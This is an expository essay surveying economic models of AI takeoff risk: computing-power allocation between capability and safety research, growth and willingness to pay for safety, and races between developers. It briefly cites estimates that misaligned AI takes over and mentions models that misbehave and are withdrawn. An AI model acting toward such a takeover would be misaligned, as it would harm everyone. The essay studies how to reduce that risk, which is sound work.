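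Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range. His lower figure, 25 percent, matches a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of the probability that misaligned AI will take over by 2100.

### Three equations

Capability, F, grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where K is the company's total computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research done with AI of capability F. Gan assumes that K doubles every six months and that φ rises tenfold over the takeoff period. K therefore grows eightfold in 18 months, and research becomes 10 × √8, or about 28, times as fast. Capability reaches its halfway point only in month 15 and covers the other half in the last three months.

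Safety knowledge, S, grows at the monthly rate

dS/dt = 0.086 × (½ + ½√(q/0.05))

where q is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. At the usual 5 percent, the bracket equals 1, and a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the company also learns by studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only a fifth, and giving safety all the computing power makes it 2.7 times as fast. In the main version, safety research is equally productive at every level of capability, so all safety progress comes from time and none from the arrival of stronger models.

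The hazard combines state risk and step risk:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state risk per month, and k(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained. At full speed, each contributes half of the hazard. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, when capability moves through the second half of its range. The hazard rate rises from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end.

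| Quantity | Baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75 percent | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Longest permitted delay | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment of a rival's catch-up time |
| Capability, safety and customer shares | 50, 5 and 45 percent | Assumed |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
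| Speed-up of research from better AI | Tenfold by the end | Assumed |
| Split and timing of the hazard | Half state risk, three quarters late | Assumed |
| Productivity of safety research | Removes 8.3 percent of later hazard a month | Fitted to the 40 percent judgment |

To get the last number, Gan supposes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. During the pause, computing power stops growing and safety research keeps its usual share. A year of learning multiplies all later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.086), or 0.356, which reduces the full-speed total of 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds only 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous. The new total is 0.511, which is a 40 percent risk.

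### Why halving capability research costs only four months

If computing power were constant, a company that halved the share it gave to capability research would do that research at 71 percent of its former speed. Takeoff would then take 25.5 months instead of 18, a delay of 7.5 months. But computing power quadruples every year, so research speed doubles every year, not counting any speedup from better AI. The total research done by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1.

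At full speed, this quantity reaches 1.83 in month 18. A company with half the share needs it to reach 1.83 × √2, or 2.59, which takes 22.1 months, a delay of only 4.1 months. Help from better AI does not change this calculation, because that help depends on the capability reached, not on the date.

The cut frees a quarter of the company's computing power for other uses, but it gives safety researchers only about four extra months.

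### Should customers or capability research pay?

Gan compares the two sources of computing power by how much service customers lose under each. He measures services by the square root of computing power times model quality, so each further cut hurts customers more. In his main case, customers may lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth. If all the extra computing power for safety research comes from customers, at a constant rate, their share falls from 45 to 35 percent, the safety share rises from 5 to 15 percent, and every level of capability still arrives on its original date.

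Taking computing power for safety research from capability research, rather than from customers, gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each level of capability is reached. It also prolongs exposure to state risk, but this adds less risk than the extra learning removes. Near the customer-funded allocation, moving a percentage point of computing power from capability research to safety research reduces hazard by 25 percent more than moving a point from customers.

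However, the delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the end of takeoff, when the company no longer needs computing power for capability research. If customers can immediately use all the computing power this frees, their share then jumps to 95 percent, so any delay is a large loss to them. They lose 68 percent more in services when a percentage point of computing power is taken from capability research than when it is taken from them directly. Hazard falls by only 25 percent more, so the regulator should take the computing power from customers.

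If customers cannot use more than their original 45 percent of computing power, they gain much less when takeoff ends. Taking a percentage point for safety research from capability research then reduces customers' benefit by 6 percent less than taking it directly from customers, and it also reduces the hazard more. The two sources are equally good if customers can use 63.5 percent of computing power after takeoff. Customers are the better source above this funding threshold, but below it some of the computing power should also come from capability research.

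The threshold depends heavily on how quickly extra services lose value. If Gan replaces the square root with a fourth root, the threshold rises to 240 percent. No customer share can be that high, so taking computing power from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much customers can use. Short-run estimates of demand for AI services imply an even faster loss of value, although customers may respond more over a longer period. Taking computing power from capability research also sacrifices less if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the total, which Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest is possible. The conclusion that safety research should take its computing power from customers is therefore much less secure than the explanation of what that conclusion depends on.

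The size of the sacrifice also affects where safety research should get its computing power. As customers keep less computing power, each further cut hurts them more. Even if they can use everything that capability research frees, taking computing power from capability research hurts them less than taking it from them directly once the permitted loss exceeds about 30 percent of their takeoff services.

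### Why safety work should come early

With constant shares, the customer-funded policy lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent. A better schedule lowers it to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. Under this schedule, the company starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety research, then reduces the share in stages to the usual 5 percent by about month 15. In the lower-risk case, constant shares reduce the risk from 25 to 16 percent, and the better schedule reduces it to 14 percent. The better schedule cuts the cumulative hazard by nearly half in both cases.

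The earlier safety knowledge is gained, the more of takeoff it protects people for. Customers also lose less early on, when the company has an eighth of its final computing power and its models are a tenth as good as the final ones. Changing the shares only once achieves most of the gain. If the company puts 26 percent of its computing power into safety for about a year and then returns to 5 percent, the risk is 52 percent. At this budget, also allowing the regulator to slow capability research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

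The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow capability progress late in takeoff, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI can help with alignment. This argument is about when to slow down, whereas giving safety research computing power taken from customers causes no delay. But Gan also compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which capability research gives all its computing power to safety research. In the baseline, pausing at the start is best and lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent.

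If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, an immediate pause is still best. If only half of early safety knowledge still applies by then, the best time to start the pause moves to month 2. If both are true, it moves to month 9, and the risk is 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Productivity may more than triple if AI systems take over much of the safety research, which would favour waiting longer.

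A short pause of this kind can also come too late. In the baseline, it adds risk if it starts in about month 17 or later, because by then the existing model is dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline

Minimising total risk can still leave the risk intolerably high in some months. In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan therefore considers a regulator who promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed 0.049 for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The regulator has to set the rules before learning how productive safety research is.

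As calculated earlier, no policy can fulfill both promises if the productivity of safety research is less than 57 percent of its fitted value, even if all computing power goes to safety research.

Gan then describes a policy, "learn-then-replay", that also builds the AI. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and does not advance capability. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed path with one eighth of the total instead of the half it would originally have needed. The other seven eighths stay in safety research. Capability reaches every level exactly a year later than on the full-speed path, and reaches its endpoint in month 30.

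This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the fitted value. At that productivity, the year of learning adds 1.96 to S and the replay adds 2.78, for a total of 4.74, which divides the hazard by about 114. The earlier minimum required only a 57-fold reduction because it included the danger of running the final model but left out the equal danger of advancing to it. Nobody has shown whether any policy can keep both promises when productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the fitted value.

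When safety research is 69 percent as productive as the fitted estimate, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan compares this with the 75 percent risk of full-speed development, but that figure is for the full fitted productivity. At the lower productivity, full-speed development would carry a risk of about 88 percent. At the fitted productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a 2 percent risk.

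Customers receive nothing for 30 months. They lose all of their services over the first two years but only 13 percent over five years, because most of the value comes later, when computing power is plentiful and models are better. If takeoff would have taken 36 months at full speed, customers wait 48 months and lose 43 percent of their services over five years.

Better evidence about safety research reduces the services customers lose because of the promises. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the company needs to learn for only 7.5 months. It then gives 21 percent of its computing power to capability, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of five-year services, a third of what they would lose if the regulator had to allow for lower productivity. The risk at the fitted productivity is 8 percent.

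Keeping the hazard under the ceiling does not by itself keep the total risk low. A hazard of 0.049 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent risk. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end.

A regulator can instead fix the shares of computing power, which settles the dates but leaves the risk uncertain. The AI Futures Project suggests at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. It would make companies publish nearly all of this safety work, so they would have to share any capability gains with competitors. Gan models a similar rule with 25 percent for safety and 7.7 percent for capability, which delays the end of takeoff by a year. At the fitted productivity, the risk falls from 75 to about 16 percent. If safety research achieves nothing, the same rule raises the risk by 5 percentage points, because the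 delay adds state risk.

### How much depends on the 40 percent judgment

The low risks in both papers depend on treating the AI Futures Project's 40 percent as the result of a year of ordinary safety research. The group was describing a cap on risk, which would also push companies to use safer but more expensive designs, monitor their models more closely and withdraw models that misbehave. Gan credits the whole improvement to 12 more months of research at the usual 5 percent share, which he acknowledges is a modelling choice. If part of the improvement came from the other measures, safety research is less productive than he assumes.

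In the allocation paper, Gan varies the judgment of how much risk the pause would leave. With the original judgment of 40 percent, the best customer-funded schedule leaves a risk of 51 percent. If the pause would leave 50 percent, the fitted productivity falls by 30 percent and the best schedule leaves 58 percent. If the pause would leave 30 percent, the best schedule leaves 43 percent. The funding threshold stays between 62 and 65 percent because it depends on how the two sources compare, not on how much total hazard they remove.

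The promises to stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline are more fragile. If the dangers stay the same and productivity falls by 30 percent, to 70 percent of its original level, it is barely above the 69 percent that learn-then-replay needs. A slightly larger drop than this illustrative 30 percent would leave the regulator without a policy known to keep both promises. Lowering the full-speed risk to 25 percent does not change the required productivity, but only because Gan also lowers the ceiling to about 0.010 a month.

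### Danger after takeoff and other omissions

The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, for example because the final AI is still under control and helps align its successors. Gan tests a version in which the state risk of the final model continues and shrinks only as safety research goes on. Full-speed development then almost certainly leads to catastrophe, and a constant customer-funded policy that gives about 15 percent of computing power to safety still leaves a 99 percent risk. The 51 percent result therefore covers only the risk during takeoff.

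The two papers leave out a rival's responses. They also assume that the company obeys every rule and that the regulator can tell safety research from capability research. For their main results, they assume that safety work does not advance capability.

In the model, total computing power grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does. In practice, a company allowed to use only a small share of its computing power for capability research could buy more chips to regain its speed. If it doubled its computing power, the regulator would have to halve the permitted share to keep capability research at the same pace.

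## Adding economic growth and society's willingness to pay for safety

Gan calculates how much service customers lose when a regulator promises to cap both risk and delay, but does not assess whether the extra safety is worth that loss. Growth economists use people's preferences to judge how much is worth giving up for safety. Richer people will usually give up more, so faster growth might lower the total risk even if it brings risky technologies sooner.

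### Why richer people buy more safety

The economist Charles Jones worked out the basic trade-off in 2016. Clancy's *When Technology Goes Bad* describes it as a choice between having more things and staying alive. Innovation might give people 2 percent more each year, but it carries a small chance that somebody invents something that kills them.

Whether innovation is worth the risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a parameter, γ. An extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) to someone with consumption c, so with γ = 2, doubling a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much to them. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life.

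*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) values a year of an average American's life at about six times yearly consumption per person. If today's consumption is set at 1 and γ = 2, a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and always stays below 7. If consumption doubles, a year of life becomes worth 13 times the new yearly consumption, compared with only 6.7 times when γ = 1. When γ is high, people therefore become willing to give up a much larger share of their income for the same reduction in risk as they get richer. In Jones's 2016 model, this can make it best to slow growth, redirect research towards life-saving technologies, or even stop developing risky ones.

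### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Jones's life-saving technologies protect individuals. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, adapted the model to dangers that threaten everyone at once. Workers and scientists produce either consumption goods or safety goods, such as pandemic protection or more reliable locks on nuclear weapons. The hazard is

hazard rate = k × C^ε × Z^(−β)

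where C is the world's total consumption, Z is its total supply of safety goods, and k is a constant. The elasticities ε and β give the strength of each effect. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, 1 percent more consumption raises the hazard by 0.4 percent, and 1 percent more safety lowers it by 0.3 percent. If both double, the hazard rises by 7 percent, so a society that always spends the same share of its resources on safety becomes steadily less safe.

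But people change that share as they get richer. While they are poor, they put almost everything into consumption and the hazard rises. As they get richer, they move workers and then scientists into safety, until the hazard peaks and falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and had already studied a similar one for pollution. In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and keeps rising for a few hundred years, and humanity has a 19.3 percent chance of surviving in the long run.

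Aschenbrenner then doubled population growth, which drives economic growth in this model, from 1 to 2 percent a year for 30 years. The hazard rises faster at first, and someone looking back centuries later would conclude that the extra growth had been a mistake. But people also become rich enough to care about safety sooner, and the long-run chance of survival rises to 20.8 percent. If population instead grows by 2 percent a year for 40 years and then not at all for 40, people end up no richer than they would have been without the boom, and the chance of survival falls by 0.17 percentage points.

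A small change in the elasticities can reverse these results. Suppose population grows by 1 percent a year and consumption per person stays constant. Growth in total consumption then raises the hazard by 0.4 percent a year. At the lower end of the estimates that Aschenbrenner cites, total safety goods can grow by at most 1.5 percent a year in the long run, which lowers the hazard by 0.45 percent a year. If ε were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the hazard would keep rising even with nearly everyone working on safety, and catastrophe would be certain. Aschenbrenner found no good data on either elasticity.

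### Passing through dangerous technology faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the argument in simpler parts. They begin without any safety policy. The hazard h(A) depends only on the level of technology, A, which includes both dangerous inventions and protective ones. If technology advances at speed v(A) when it is at level A, the time spent near that level is proportional to 1/v(A), and the cumulative hazard is

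H = ∫ h(A) / v(A) dA

Doubling the speed over a range of technology halves the cumulative hazard from that range. If a society takes 100 years to cross a range with an average hazard of 0.2 percent a year, its cumulative hazard is 0.2, which means an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. At twice the speed, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 and the chance is 9.5 percent, although the society reaches the most dangerous levels of technology sooner.

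Stopping keeps the hazard at its present level forever, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this to returning the world to 1924. The yearly hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

This model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. If the hazard never falls far enough, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration then leaves H infinite, though a permanent one can sometimes make it finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a reason for the hazard to fall.

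### Letting society choose how much safety to buy

In the second part of their model, a planner chooses x, the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy:

consumption = A × x

hazard rate = k × A^α × x^β

An x of 0.9 means that people give up 10 percent of what they could consume, for example by paying for pandemic detection or by banning risky production. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. If people instead keep their old level of consumption and put all the new capacity into safety, x halves and so does the hazard (2 × ¼ = ½). The hazard falls in this case because β is larger than α. If β were not larger, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink towards zero.

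The planner weighs consumption against survival, and may care little about the distant future. At first the best choice is x = 1, with no sacrifice for safety, and the hazard grows by 2 percent a year, as fast as technology. After a turning point, x starts to fall, in the long run by 1.2 percent a year. Consumption then grows by 0.8 percent a year instead of 2, and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year, halving about every 173 years.

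Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. At the best policy, the welfare people lose by giving up the last 1 percent of consumption equals the value of the extra safety. This loss is proportional to C^(1−γ), and the value of the extra safety is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of the future. With γ above 1, the value of the future has a ceiling, while the loss shrinks towards zero as people get richer. The hazard therefore shrinks towards zero too, fast enough for H to be finite. With γ = 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which adds up without limit, and with γ below 1 the hazard never approaches zero. Most estimates, from evidence such as asset prices and working hours, put γ above 1.

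Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this model with γ = 1.5, starting in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In the simulation, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving from now on.

They then suppose that technology jumps ahead by ten years. Society skips a decade in which the cumulative hazard would have been only 0.011, so the chance of survival rises by only about 0.7 percentage points.

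A longer acceleration also helps because people who expect a richer future have more to lose, so they spend more on safety before the extra wealth arrives. Growth can also be too slow for humanity to survive in the long run. With the simulation's parameter values, if technology grows only as a power of time, t^k, long-run survival is possible only if k is above 5.

The simulated planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this may be unappealing, and note that a hazard function that behaved differently near x = 1 would make safety spending start earlier without changing the long-run results.

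### When the advance itself is dangerous

The results so far are for state risk. To include step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress, v:

hazard rate = k × A^α × v^ζ × x^β

If the exponent ζ (zeta) is 1, total risk is the same at any speed. Gan assumes this for step risk, and Jones assumed it in his 2016 model. Doubling the speed raises total risk by 41 percent if ζ is 1.5 and lowers it by 29 percent if ζ is 0.5.

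A safety policy makes acceleration less dangerous. Once society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values of β and γ. When several dangers arrive together, the planner has more reason to spend on safety, and the same spending can protect against all of them. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases helps against accidents at every laboratory. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula overstates how much the same safety effort can protect against several dangers. Before society starts making sacrifices, which the world has not yet done in their simulation, the limit on ζ is still 1.

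In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) shift the emphasis to finding the speed of growth that minimises total risk, which they conclude is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay in a business newsletter, quotes the revision on the case where the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. The safest speed can then be finite, but it remains above zero if there is any state risk.

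An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the state hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and the step hazard is 0.4 percent a year at today's speed and rises with the square of speed. The table gives the total hazard over the amount of progress that would take one year at today's speed.

| Speed | State hazard | Step hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 0.05 percent | 0.8 percent | 0.85 percent |
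| Today's | 0.1 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Half | 0.2 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.4 percent |
| A quarter | 0.4 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.5 percent |

In this example, half speed is safest, and quarter speed is as dangerous as today's speed. 2PM drew this conclusion from the paper: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." That advice would be wrong here for any society already moving faster than half speed.

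If all the danger comes from new steps, stopping permanently makes a society completely safe, whereas slowing down only delays the remaining steps.

### Safety that improves on its own schedule

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Suppose the hazard is proportional to A × x, but x now follows a fixed timetable that nobody can speed up:

x = 1/(1 + t)²

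Here x stands for policies and tools that make people steadily safer whatever happens to the rest of technology. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k with k = ½, the hazard is proportional to (1 + t)^(−1.5), and its total over all time is finite. If faster progress raises k to 1½, the hazard is proportional to (1 + t)^(−0.5), and the total is infinite, so catastrophe becomes certain.

Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year in both cases. With slow technology, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 2 percent. With fast technology, it is 17 percent within a century, 46 percent within a thousand years and 86 percent within ten thousand. The hazard falls every year in both cases, but with fast technology it falls too slowly to keep the total risk low.

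This case matters for AI because Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up equally. Companies that race to build more capable AI speed up only one of these factors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that legislation and international agreements have their own timetables. Some safety research also depends mainly on time.

Suppose safety work halves the hazard every two years regardless of how fast capability advances, and developers slow capability progress by 1 percent throughout. They then spend 1 percent longer at each level, which adds state risk. But a level that was t years away now arrives 0.01t years later, by which time safety work has lowered its hazard by a further 0.35t percent. The slowdown therefore reduces the risk from every level more than 2.9 years away and increases the risk from nearer ones.

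Growing wealth is also unlikely to provide safety in time if AI advances as fast as in Gan's scenario. Suppose consumption grows by 10 percent a year during the 18 months of takeoff. With γ = 2, the share of consumption that people are willing to pay for safety rises by about 19 percent, while the monthly hazard in Gan's model at full speed rises by a factor of about 240. The prospect of future wealth also adds little to willingness to pay, because even unlimited consumption would raise the yearly utility of life only from 6 to 7.

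Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is compatible with regulating risky technologies, because growth in their model makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They advise people who care only about survival to support safety measures that are well targeted and do little to slow general technological progress. Limiting the most dangerous AI research could meet that standard, unlike slowing the whole economy.

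### How long to run a risky AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how long society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He simplifies by letting all the growth and all the danger happen at once, after which the survivors enjoy their new level of consumption forever. Society should keep using the AI as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

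where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. With these numbers, society should stop when that multiple reaches 10. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, much faster if γ is high. The first three columns of results below are Jones's, and the last follows from his utility functions.

| γ | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Risk of extinction | Highest one-time risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
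|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33 percent | Any risk below 100 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4 percent | 14 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2 percent | 8 percent |

If the danger is 2 percent a year instead of 1, society should not use the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right, because the multiple at which it should stop is 5 and Americans are already above that.

Poorer people would accept more risk. With γ = 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own yearly consumption. Even if the AI carried a 2 percent risk of extinction each year, they would want to use it for more than five years, accepting a 10 percent risk overall. Since extinction would kill everyone, a global decision has to favour one group's preferences over another's.

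Jones's main exception is an AI that also helps people live longer. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can justify much larger risks, even if γ is high. High risks can be acceptable in Bostrom's model of when to deploy a superintelligence for the same reason.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also weighs scenarios where AI brings abundance against ones where it causes an existential catastrophe. The last column of the table shows that Jones's comparison depends heavily on how strongly people dislike risk, which γ also measures.

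### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Society can also keep the AI and pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease that, by his rough measure, killed about 0.3 percent of those it infected or threatened. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that $100,000 would justify spending around 5 percent of GDP a year if the money removed the whole risk.

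Jones then allows for spending that works imperfectly. In his baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction at the end of the next ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If society spends a share s of its GDP in each of the ten years, the remaining risk is

risk = 0.5 percent + 0.5 percent × e^(−6.93s)

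He calculates that the best share is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large. The average across many random combinations of assumptions is above 8 percent. These figures don't include the welfare of future generations.

These shares look too large for a 1 percent risk. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, but Jones values removing all of the removable risk at about 0.6 of a year's GDP. His condition for the best share appears to include ten years of benefits but only one year of costs. If it included all ten years of costs, the best share would be zero at a 1 percent risk, 8.3 percent of GDP a year at a 5 percent risk, and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk.

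The case for very high spending therefore depends on a higher estimate of the danger. Such estimates are common. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. The case also depends on whether spending reduces the risk at all, and Jones's assumption about that is as uncertain as Gan's about the productivity of safety research.

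### Whether the danger really falls as people get richer

The growth models support the idea that humanity is in a "time of perils", a temporary period of high risk. If the danger never falls, preventing a catastrophe today only postpones it. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for this idea, but he rejects that argument. He objects that in Aschenbrenner's model danger comes from consumption, while in practice the most worrying dangers probably come from new technology. Consuming less would not necessarily make that technology safer.

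Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model avoids the problem because the hazard rises directly with technology. This answers part of the objection, but they still assume that people can lower the hazard at any level of technology by giving up consumption. That is plausible if the sacrifice includes banning dangerous research and paying for defences, but much less plausible if a few developers can go ahead regardless.

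The long-run results also depend on a hazard function that can approach zero. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, enough sacrifice can bring the hazard as close to zero as people like. Jones's formula has a minimum that no spending can remove, although he applies it to a single danger and not to every future year. If a hazard of 0.01 percent a year always remained, humanity would have at most a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 100,000. Growth could still reduce the danger in the next few centuries, but it could not make humanity permanently safe.

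The most practical objection is to the assumption of a planner. Safety from extinction benefits everyone, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it, and Aschenbrenner acknowledged in 2019 that real societies probably spend too little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that governments fall far short of the best policy even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

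Suppose whoever sets policy counts only a tenth of what humanity would lose in a catastrophe, as a country with a tenth of the world's population might. With the parameter values from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, serious spending on safety then begins about 77 years later, when the hazard is more than four times its peak in the case where policy counts the full loss. Humanity's chance of survival drops from 65 percent to roughly 10 percent.

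Even then, a leap forward in all technology would lower the total risk, because society would skip some dangerous years and become willing to pay for safety sooner. Undervaluing safety is therefore not enough to make general growth harmful in this model. Growth becomes harmful if safety does not respond to it, as in the example with a fixed timetable.

Competition between AI developers could cause such a failure. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) combines economic growth with a race and finds that if racing makes the competitors richer, they eventually become rich enough to stop. But before then, they often take more risk than a planner would.

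## Adding competing developers

A planner who speeds up AI development bears all the danger this causes. A competing developer shares that danger with everyone else but keeps the advantage of being first, so it may cut precautions or go faster than any of the competitors would like. Researchers model such races to find out when this happens and how much risk it adds.

### Skimping on safety to finish first

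*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the probability of disaster depends on the winner's precautions and not on the losers'.

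A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is that a disaster becomes more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

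s × e / μ = 1/n, or s = μ / (e × n)

If this exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, more teams and more enmity both make the winner less careful. A higher μ makes the winner more careful, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

If every team knows every other team's skill, the danger depends on the size of the leader's lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must lower its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e) to it. These values are equal at s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the leader is secure. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent risk of disaster.

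The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race with μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if no team knows any skill level | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
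| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60 percent | 72 percent | 67 percent |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own skill. In that case only the less skilled teams take risks, and a less skilled team rarely wins against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent if skill is private, but raises it from 10 percent to 22 percent if skill is public.

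### Luck and the gap between rivals

The danger of public information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck play a part in a race between two states. If a state's score is k, its chance of winning is

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.3 gives a 65 percent chance of winning when m = 2 and a 99.8 percent chance when m = 20.

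Two states that learn each other's skill may find that they are far apart in skill and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races, so public information is safer than private information in other races. They also find that the risk grows if the loser's precautions matter too, because each state then leaves some of the work of preventing a disaster to the other.

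In both models, the competitors choose their safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using a more powerful version makes the state more likely to win the race but also makes a shared disaster more likely. This is the safety-performance tradeoff, the competitive performance a developer gives up for more safety.

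A state that is behind has the strongest reason to gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. A disaster costs it 1, and losing costs it e, which is less than 1. If gambling wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d, gambling is worthwhile when

w × e > d × (1 − e)

With a 20 percent chance of disaster, a state with an enmity of 0.3 gambles only if its chance of winning is above 47 percent. At an enmity of 0.6, that threshold falls to 13 percent.

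This simplified case shows why a close race can be either safer or more dangerous than an uneven one. Stafford and colleagues find that if enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners while behind, and the risk falls if it catches up. Export controls that keep a rival behind could therefore reduce the danger from a weak or moderately hostile rival but increase it from a strong and very hostile one.

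### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and putting more into safety reduces the chance that its AGI causes "doom". If more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous.

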